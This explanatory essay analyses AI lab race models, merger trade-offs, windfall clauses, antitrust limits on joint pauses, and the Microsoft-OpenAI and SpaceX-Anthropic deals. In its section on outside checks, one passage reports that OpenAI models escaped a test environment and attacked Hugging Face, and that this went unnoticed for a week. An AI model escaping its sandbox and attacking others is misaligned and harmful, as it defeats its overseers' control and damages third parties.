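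where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is *Nr* instead of *r* because each lab counts only one *N*th of the hazard its speed adds. The second term is the value of taking the prize from a rival. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule.

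| | Computers used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With one lab, the formula reduces to *r*, so a single owner would go as slowly as labs under the common rule.

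In Gan's model, each lab has its own computers, so going from three labs to two is more like closing a lab than merging it with another. Giving the closed lab's computers to the other two would not change the result much, because the result depends on how much computing goes into research, and labs with more computers would use a smaller share of them for it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues get their result from firms moving resources into safety, whereas Gan fixes safety at 5% of computing and gets the result from delay alone.

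The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three labs would use half their computers for research. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. Gan also leaves out what customers would gain from better AI, which is partly why a single owner in the model would almost stop capability research. A real monopolist with products to sell would probably go faster.

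### Stopping without a merger

In Gan's model, a common rule achieves as much as a single owner and leaves the labs separate. Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one of the three slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Open publication would also work in theory, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In practice, labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

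In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why. In their model, each of two firms advances a technology until it decides to stop for good. The danger grows as the leading firm advances, and it ends only when both have stopped. After stopping, a firm still earns from what it has built, but its profits shrink if its rival continues.

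Competing firms never stop earlier than a monopolist would. But if each can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever. At some point the danger of continuing outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm that assumes its rival will go no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

This result can fail if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that expects its rival to race on for a long time before noticing does little to reduce the danger by stopping, so both may continue until disaster. Faster monitoring prevents this, although each firm still prefers to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

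Good monitoring can provide part of the benefit of a merger, but that benefit may not last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but causes instability near the end, when a firm may try to break away.

### Sharing the winnings

Firms can also weaken the race by sharing cash-flow rights. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) develops this idea by extending a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, each firm has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner avoids disaster, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the loser's "enmity", or how much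 it minds losing.

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the next firm's by Δ, and the leader chooses a safety level *s*, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the second firm must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected utility would then be almost *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* for losing, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. The second firm gains by overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20%.

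In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more firms make the race more dangerous because the two most capable are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 83% with two firms and 92% with five. Better information can also increase the risk. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result because their firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond, while Armstrong and colleagues' firms learn how close the race is and then choose their safety levels once.

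Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner in the example must give half its prize to causes that every firm values at 80% of its own profits. The second firm now has less to gain by overtaking. The leader can raise its safety from 20% to 36% without losing the race, and both firms benefit:

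| | No clause | Half the prize pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 20% | 36% |
| Leader's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Second firm's expected payoff | 0.10 | 0.23 |

A pledge of five sixths would make this race completely safe. Bova and colleagues find that firms often benefit from joining a clause with a pledge of this kind, and benefit most when the race is most dangerous. To stop firms from waiting for others to sign, the clause could be written to take effect only once all of them have joined.

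The clause leaves every firm in control of its own project, so it avoids the dangers of a single owner. Its weak point is enforcement, because a firm that wins the race might be powerful enough to ignore a court. The clause also doesn't discourage a founder who wants to be first for reasons other than money.

### The case for one project

A catastrophe at any project can hurt everyone, so each extra project adds a source of danger. If three projects each had an independent 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27%. Combining the projects would leave one source of danger and end the race between them.

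A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that it would have fewer systems to defend and probably more government help. It might also build a longer lead over China by pooling its members' computers. That lead could let it pause when AI became most dangerous, which a developer with a close rival would hesitate to do.

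### The case against

A single project would have extraordinary power. With no competitors to take its customers, it could keep its best models for itself instead of selling them. It could also secretly train them to serve a particular person, and few people outside the project would have the skill to discover this. Forethought considers safeguards, such as letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, but regards them as less robust than competition. A project with enough power could abandon them. Forethought warns that, at worst, a small group could seize permanent control of a country.

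Combining projects also creates a single point of failure. If the combined project's leaders misjudge a risk, or a thief steals its weights, no independent Western project of similar ability would be left to take over or help with the defence. Forethought adds that a combined project would be a more attractive target and might provoke China to centralise its own work and speed up.

Combining projects may hurt research by reducing the variety of approaches. Suppose three projects try different ways of making AI safe, each with an independent 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 66%, and the other projects can then copy it. A single project could fund all three approaches, but one group of managers would choose them and might cancel an unpopular one too early. Separate projects therefore improve the chance of a discovery, but they also add to the risk of a catastrophe,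 because a failure at any one of them may be enough to cause it.

Rivals and other outsiders can also check a developer's claims. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The incident shows how much a developer can miss about its own systems, although Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, not because it was auditing OpenAI.

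Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It expected that governments could regulate the worst effects of racing between separate firms. That expectation looks weaker in late 2026. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, promising safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed.

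The race models also weaken the case for partial mergers, because most of the safety benefit comes from eliminating the last rival. In Gan's figures, going from five labs to three reduces the risk only from 81% to 75%, going from three to two reduces it to 53%, and going from two to one reduces it to 6%. The simpler example above has the same pattern. But eliminating the last rival also removes the last check on the winner's power. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately argues only against a dominant project, suggests that having several projects could remove much of the worry about power.

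### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The aim was to avoid a late race that left too little time for safety. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

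OpenAI's 2018 promise would have moved staff and perhaps computers to the leading safe project without an auction. Keeping it would also have required OpenAI to give up enormous private value for others' benefit. That was easier for a nonprofit to promise than for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of outside investment to carry out.

OpenAI's first restructuring proposal, in December 2024, did not mention the promise. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then insisted that the new company adopt the whole Charter as the principles for pursuing its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions. But OpenAI did not put the promise in the new company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

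In March 2026 critics argued that the trigger in OpenAI's Charter had already been met, so OpenAI should stop competing. To prove this, they would have to show that a particular rival was close to AGI, likely to reach it first and safe enough to deserve help. OpenAI could dispute each point, and no one else has authority under the Charter to decide. The technical lead changes often, so it is especially hard to say who will reach AGI first.

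On April 26, 2026, OpenAI published new principles without the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI must "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Such collaboration might involve a pause, but the principles don't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* calls the new position on competition a 180-degree shift.

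OpenAI did not state in the new principles that they replace the Charter, and a blog post could not release it from its agreements with the attorneys general. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain argued that those agreements still required OpenAI to follow the Charter. It asked the company to confirm that promise in its first annual mission report, due that autumn, and to explain how it would carry the promise out. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that OpenAI met their terms, and they reserved the right to go to court.

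The Charter probably still binds OpenAI, but only weakly. The attorneys general could object if the company openly abandoned it. They would have much more trouble proving that OpenAI must stop work now and help a particular competitor. Nothing in the agreements clearly gives that competitor a right to demand help.

### Antitrust law

Even if OpenAI were willing to stop competing, it would need legal advice before making such an agreement with a rival. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them.

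Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause might count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. The risk depends on the design:

- A lab that decides alone to pause has made no agreement, so it has little to fear under Section 1.
- Labs could each sign a contract with the same auditor, which would test their models and order pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still restrict what the others could sell.
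- A formal agreement between the labs carries the most risk.

The features that would make a pause work also make it legally dangerous. Binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating help prove that an agreement exists. The quick, reliable monitoring that firms need in Fudenberg and Koh's model could become evidence against them.

Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state officials who don't have to follow federal policy.

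Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit on September 18, 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Under Felstead's account of the law, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and similar public statements are not obviously enough. But the suit shows that a developer can face legal costs before it has paused anything.

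The White House accord, signed eleven days later, commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Gan notes that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, although the accord doesn't limit the speed of development. Pooling research is easier to defend than a pause, because federal law applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures. Authorities also examine the likely effects of a full merger before deciding whether to oppose it. They might well block a merger between two leading developers, but the law could still treat a temporary pause agreed by independent firms more harshly than a permanent merger.

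The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that they explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reached specified capability levels. Developers that obeyed the law would not be conspiring, and it would also bind American developers that refused to join a voluntary pause. In June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.

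## How do contracts divide control when the future is unknown?

Developers that stay separate can still work together by contract, but no contract can cover everything an AI project might do in the next ten years. A contract with such gaps is called incomplete. When something happens that it doesn't cover, the party with the power to decide what to do can demand better terms from the other.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

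In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed that owning an asset means having the right to make every decision about it that no contract has given to someone else. Hart and John Moore developed the theory further in 1990. *A Theory of the Firm Based on Haggling, Coordination, and Rent-Seeking* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2018) retells one of Grossman and Hart's examples, in which a power plant is next to a coal mine. If the contract between them doesn't specify how much ash the coal may contain, the mine's owner decides, unless the power company buys the mine and gains the right to decide for itself.

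This power also affects who is willing to invest. Suppose a research firm could spend $30 billion adapting its model to one cloud company's computers, and the work would generate $50 billion in earnings. Nobody can describe the finished work well enough in advance to set a price for it, so the two firms bargain once it is done. If the research firm can't use the result without the cloud company and they split the earnings evenly, each gets $25 billion. The research firm would lose $5 billion, so it doesn't invest, although the work would have produced a total gain of $20 billion. This is the hold-up problem, in which one firm can use a gap in the contract to claim a share of the earnings from an investment that the other firm paid for.

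Now suppose the research firm owns the adapted model and could take it to another cloud company, where it would earn 40. It won't accept less than 40, so the two firms bargain only over the remaining 10. If they split that evenly, the research firm gets 45 and the cloud company gets 5. The research firm makes a profit of 15, so it goes ahead.

The cloud company also gains, because it gets 5 instead of nothing. If it had owned the model at the start and had no other use for it, it would have gained even by giving the model away. The firms can trade the right that makes the investment worthwhile, even though they can't write a contract about the investment itself.

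Ownership encourages the firm to invest here only because the fallback of 40 depends on the work. A patent that earned 40 whether or not the firm invested would make the firm richer but give it no extra reason to spend 30.

In this theory, control should go to the party whose decision to invest depends on having it, which is more precise than the usual summary that control should go to the party whose investment matters most. Suppose the cloud company could also spend 30 on a data centre designed for the model, creating another 70. It would build the data centre even without owning the model, because half of 70 covers its cost. If the research firm owns the model, both firms invest and the joint gain is 20 + 40 = 60. If the cloud company owns it, only the cloud company invests, and the gain is 40. The research firm should therefore have control, even though its investment is worth less. But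 if the data centre created only 58, half of that wouldn't cover the cost, so the cloud company would also need control to invest. It should then be the owner, since its investment would add 28 and the research firm's only 20.

Grossman, Hart and Moore assume that the firms always reach an agreement, so the only loss comes from investments that nobody makes. Baliga and Sjöström study the opposite case, with private information but no early investments. In their model, two firms each design a product to work either mainly with the other's product or with everyone's. Both benefit if they make the same choice. If only one firm opens its product to everyone, it gains at its partner's expense.

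If the firms are separate, each wants compensation for giving up the gain from exploiting its partner. A firm that never meant to exploit its partner can pretend that it did, so an agreement has to compensate every firm, and there may not be enough money to do so. Baliga and Sjöström find that separate firms can cooperate efficiently when the benefit of matching choices is larger than the gain from exploitation, and that a single owner does better when the benefit is smaller. Good outside options encourage investment in Grossman and Hart's theory, but here they can prevent an agreement. Before Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business, for example, Nokia sometimes kept phones secret from Microsoft, which then changed its phone software in ways it later regretted.

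### Control that shifts on an event

In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a contract can move control from a founder to an investor, or back, when a stated event occurs. In their model, the founder has no money and enjoys running the project, while the investor cares only about financial returns.

In an invented example, the investor must put in 60 and receives all the money the project makes. The project is equally likely to turn out promising or weak, and whoever has control then decides whether to continue or sell it.

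| | Money if it continues | Founder's enjoyment if it continues | Money if it is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Weak | 20 | 40 | 70 |

The best decisions are to continue a promising project, which yields a total of 120, and to sell a weak one for 70. An investor who always had control would sell both, and the founder would have no cash to pay the investor to continue the promising one. A founder who always had control would demand at least 40 to sell a weak project, leaving the investor with at most 30. The investor would then expect no more than 55 on average and wouldn't put in 60. If the founder controls promising projects and the investor controls weak ones, each makes the best decision, and the investor expects 75 on average.

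This works only if a court can tell which event has occurred. Ordinary loans meet this condition because a borrower has either made a payment or missed it.

### Microsoft's licence and the AGI exception

In the best-known agreement of this kind in AI, by contrast, the investor stood to lose rights if the project succeeded. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power but that building a product would change its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

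Microsoft's contract with OpenAI became public in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that the resulting system would fall outside Microsoft's licences.

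OpenAI accepted Microsoft's money because it saw no better source. After Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, Sam Altman texted Elon Musk that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars. He thought Microsoft could provide the money "with the least compromise", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Microsoft had a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, and OpenAI could still release its work itself.

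This division fits the property-rights theory reasonably well. Computing power is easy to specify in a contract because the parties can count chips and hours. Research is much harder to specify, so there was a case for leaving any decisions the contract didn't assign to the researchers and protecting Microsoft by other means.

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that Microsoft probably found the exception easy to concede while AGI seemed remote. Suppose Microsoft could spend 30 on computers for OpenAI and earn 50 from the licence, but would earn nothing if OpenAI declared AGI first. If the chance of that is 5%, Microsoft expects to earn 47.5 and invests, but at 50% it expects only 25, less than it would spend, and doesn't invest. The clause that did little harm in 2019 could therefore discourage investment as AI improved.

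It also let OpenAI threaten to declare AGI. In this example, after building the computers, Microsoft would pay up to 50 to prevent a declaration, even if OpenAI never intended to make one. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

A later agreement seems to have reduced that threat. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had signed undisclosed terms in 2023. Under these terms, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

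The reported test depended on a forecast of how much the systems could earn, so the two companies could disagree about it long before the money arrived, even though a profit figure sounds easier for a court to check than a comparison with human workers. The test also changed the purpose of the exception, since Microsoft's licence would now exclude AGI only once it could earn enough to pay the early investors in full.

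Microsoft's influence went beyond these written rights. It had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023. But court filings described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* include messages between Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and a discussion in which four people vetted possible replacements for those directors. Because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers, Microsoft had a good deal of real authority without a vote.

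### The October 2025 terms

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a more conventional company. If OpenAI didn't finish by New Year's Eve, it stood to lose as much as $10 billion of funding, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This looks a lot like hold-up, because OpenAI had already built its business around Microsoft's computers and only OpenAI faced a deadline.

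OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on October 28. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now cover models built after AGI. Microsoft also received shares worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI gained some freedom in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could develop some products with other firms and release some model weights openly. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That promise protected Microsoft's spending on data centres more directly than control over OpenAI's research could, because a court can check whether OpenAI has bought what it agreed to buy.

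| | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, subject to a panel's verification | Payments no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's licence | Technology from before AGI | Models and products through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Models and products through 2032; not exclusive |
| Cloud providers | Microsoft only | Azure for access through APIs until AGI; more freedom elsewhere | Any provider, with products normally on Azure first |
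| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Not in the announcement | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |

(An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's licence by declaration, so Microsoft had less reason to fear for its investment. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI also weakened its motive for hold-up, though most of that motive remained. If Microsoft extracted an extra dollar from OpenAI, its stake would lose about 27 cents in value, so it would still gain about 73 cents.

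Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within computing limits, though these were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could therefore invest in its own fallback.

If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters put at about 20%. It would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise have through 2030. It would keep the weights because they didn't count as research.

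### Why AGI made a poor trigger

A panel could stop OpenAI from deciding for itself whether it has built AGI, but the panel would still have to apply a vague definition. Reuters asks what it means to outperform "most" people, how anyone could measure this without putting a system to work, and how to value many kinds of job. OpenAI and Microsoft also disagreed about the standard. Early in 2025, Microsoft's Nadella said the real benchmark would be economic growth of 10%. Late that year, OpenAI's Altman said in a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed.

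AI also improves gradually, but the contract needed a specific date. One expert might choose the date when a model first passed a set of tests, and another might wait until companies had used the model for a year. At 20% of revenue, a year's difference could be worth billions of dollars.

OpenAI would know more than the panel, at least at first, because it had trained the models and decided which ones to finish and release. It also had a financial reason to overstate how advanced its systems were, since AGI would end its payments to Microsoft. Microsoft stood to lose those payments, so it had a reason to find fault with the systems. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safe rival close to AGI has a similar problem.

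Other industries have dealt with this by choosing triggers that are easier to observe. Catastrophe bonds pay an insurer after a disaster, with money that investors put up in advance. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in a legal dispute over what their contract covered. Many such bonds now pay out based on a measurement such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of biotech companies often promise to pay more if the US regulator approves a drug by a certain date.

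A precise trigger can easily measure the wrong thing. A storm may cause huge losses without reaching the wind speed stated in the contract. An AI contract could depend on a benchmark score, but a developer could train its models to do well on that benchmark, and its makers might revise it before the contract ended. No regulator certifies AGI, so Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to choose between a vague test of what they cared about and a clear test of something else.

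Even a perfect test for AGI might not have moved control as planned. If Microsoft was still the best firm to sell the technology after AGI, both companies could have gained from a new deal that let it keep doing so. The trigger would then have mainly affected how much Microsoft had to pay.

### The April 2026 terms

In February 2026 OpenAI made an agreement with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Amazon's cloud business would also be the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

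In a joint statement on February 27, OpenAI and Microsoft said their relationship hadn't changed. They stressed that Azure still had exclusive rights to "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones (OpenAI, 2026). The word "stateless" suggests a gap in the contract, because a platform for agents usually has to remember what they have done. Foley reports that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action.

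The companies changed their agreement again on April 27. OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI models. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Foley both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, which seems right for the payments. Microsoft published the same terms, and neither company mentioned the expert panel or the research methods.

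Microsoft exchanged an uncertain claim for a safer one. Suppose OpenAI would owe Microsoft 100 by 2030, with a 30% chance that the panel would verify AGI after half had been paid and end the payments. The expected value of that claim is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85, so Microsoft would gain from guaranteed payments capped at 90 but lose if the cap were 80. The companies didn't announce the real cap, so outsiders can't tell who gained from this part of the deal.

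The cap should eventually improve OpenAI's incentives. OpenAI keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue while it pays 20%, but will keep the whole dollar once its payments reach the cap. Access to other clouds also gives OpenAI a better fallback if Microsoft makes unreasonable demands, so it can develop new products with less fear of hold-up.

Microsoft has less reason to invest in work that is useful only to OpenAI. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, reported in June that Microsoft was building leading models of its own. But its income from OpenAI didn't fall when its exclusivity ended. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). It then reported $10 billion from OpenAI for a single quarter, nearly 11%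 of its total revenue (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*). That $10 billion is about two thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average.

These figures partly reflect OpenAI's growth and purchases it had agreed to earlier, so they don't prove that the new terms encouraged investment. However, each firm still has a lot to lose if the partnership ends, as the figures show. An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%.

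### Did Amazon cause the change?

OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon may explain the April terms better than worries about AGI do. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the talks began because Microsoft feared the plan would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks.

The dates support this account. The February statement confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, and the clause was removed only two months later, after the disagreement about Amazon. But that disagreement explains the end of exclusivity much better than the end of the AGI clause, because Microsoft could have let OpenAI sell through Amazon and left the panel in place. Most plausibly, Microsoft gave up exclusivity in exchange for payments that no panel could stop.

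A planned stock-market listing may also have helped. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced a confidential filing for one (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Investors would find it hard to value a company whose largest partner might stop receiving a fifth of the company's revenue when a panel reached a verdict. But the timing doesn't prove a connection, and OpenAI said it hadn't decided when to list.

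Analysts quoted by Foley offer two more explanations. One thought ending exclusivity would help with regulators concerned about customers being locked in to Microsoft. Another pointed out that Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI and already worked with Anthropic, so exclusive access to a single developer had become less valuable to it.

The belief that AGI was close probably made all of this more urgent. Reuters reported that Altman told CNBC AGI was "near-term" and that OpenAI no longer made new deals that would end when it arrived. The exception had looked harmless in 2019, but it had become a risk that both companies wanted to remove.

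These explanations are all consistent with the property-rights theory, which predicts that a better outside option will change the bargain. But the history is a weak test of the theory, because if Microsoft had ended up with more control, an economist could just as easily have pointed to the importance of its data centres.

The public also had an interest in the AGI exception, because it would have kept the most powerful technology out of a commercial licence and under the control of a nonprofit with a public mission. By April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had negotiated away most of that protection. The OpenAI Foundation still appoints OpenAI's directors, but Microsoft's licence no longer contains an AGI exception for the foundation to enforce.

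### When AI records local knowledge

AI may also change which party should have control, because it can record knowledge that once existed only in people's heads. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) examines this possibility, starting from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners cannot collect all the knowledge scattered among people on the spot.

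Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could each be running a café in a chain. Each manager knows something about local tastes, and the café is worthless without that knowledge. If the manager can't pass the knowledge on, the manager should also own the café. Owning it would give headquarters no extra reason to invest, since it couldn't use the café without the manager's knowledge. But the manager would lose a valuable fallback and have less reason to study the neighbourhood.

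If AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café. The best owner then depends on λ and α. λ measures how much more valuable each party's investment becomes when one owner coordinates the assets. α is the share of an investment's return that a manager could achieve without headquarters.

The parties divide the earnings according to what each would add to every possible group, on average. Let *V* be the return on a little more effort by one manager, working with headquarters and only their own café. Leaving aside a term that is the same under both arrangements, the manager's reward for that effort is λ*V*/6 if headquarters owns everything and *V*/6 + α*V*/2 if the managers own their cafés. The first is larger if

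λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also invests at least as much when it is the owner, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the return alone (α = 0.2), coordination must raise returns by more than 60% to meet the condition.

A headquarters may own more information than it can use. With ten managers and the same α, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula favours central control only if λ exceeds about 2.5 when headquarters can process information from just five cafés. If AI lets it handle all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.24. Recording knowledge and processing more of it therefore both favour central control.

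The result relies on some strong assumptions:

- The parties always reach an efficient agreement after they have invested, so private information causes no failed deals.
- Managers cannot work with each other unless headquarters takes part.
- Coordination multiplies returns by the same amount whichever assets it combines.
- Once AI has recorded a manager's knowledge, headquarters can use it as well as the manager could.

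The model also includes only the value that goes to headquarters and the managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can turn into political power, and that people may invest less in their own skills. Laws may require local human decisions, and contracts between machines will still have gaps. AI may even make local ownership more attractive if it can send headquarters' knowledge to the cafés.

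Their evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer to direct when each shop baked and when it handed out free samples. In American retail, single-shop firms' share of sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. Computers probably contributed, but large chains also had advantages such as lower prices from suppliers, so this is only indirect evidence about advanced AI.

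Researchers largely hold the local knowledge in an AI developer. If AI systems recorded every experiment and the reasons behind it, a buyer would lose less when the seller's team resigned, and a sale to a more capable operator would be easier to arrange. But researchers who expected this might keep their best ideas for a company of their own.

AI may make research knowledge easier to transfer to a central owner, but cheap access to computers from several possible suppliers strengthens a developer's case for staying independent. As a rough illustration, suppose Microsoft is the headquarters and OpenAI is one of the managers. If OpenAI could achieve only 10% of the return on its work without Microsoft, common ownership would be better whenever coordination raised returns by more than 30%. If Amazon and other suppliers let it achieve 60%, coordination would have to raise returns by more than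 180%.

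## What changes hands in compute leases and licence-and-hire deals?

A developer can get what it wants from a rival without buying the company. It can rent only the rival's computers, or it can license the rival's technology and hire the people who made it. Both kinds of deal transfer only parts of a project, and they can happen much faster than a takeover.

### The Colossus lease

The largest known rental between competitors began in May 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI firm xAI, agreed to let Anthropic use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Anthropic, the deal provided more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and over 300 megawatts of capacity within a month.

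According to the prospectus for SpaceX's stock-market listing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The price covers Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, a newer site, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That works out at about $3,850 per GPU per month, or a little over $5 an hour.

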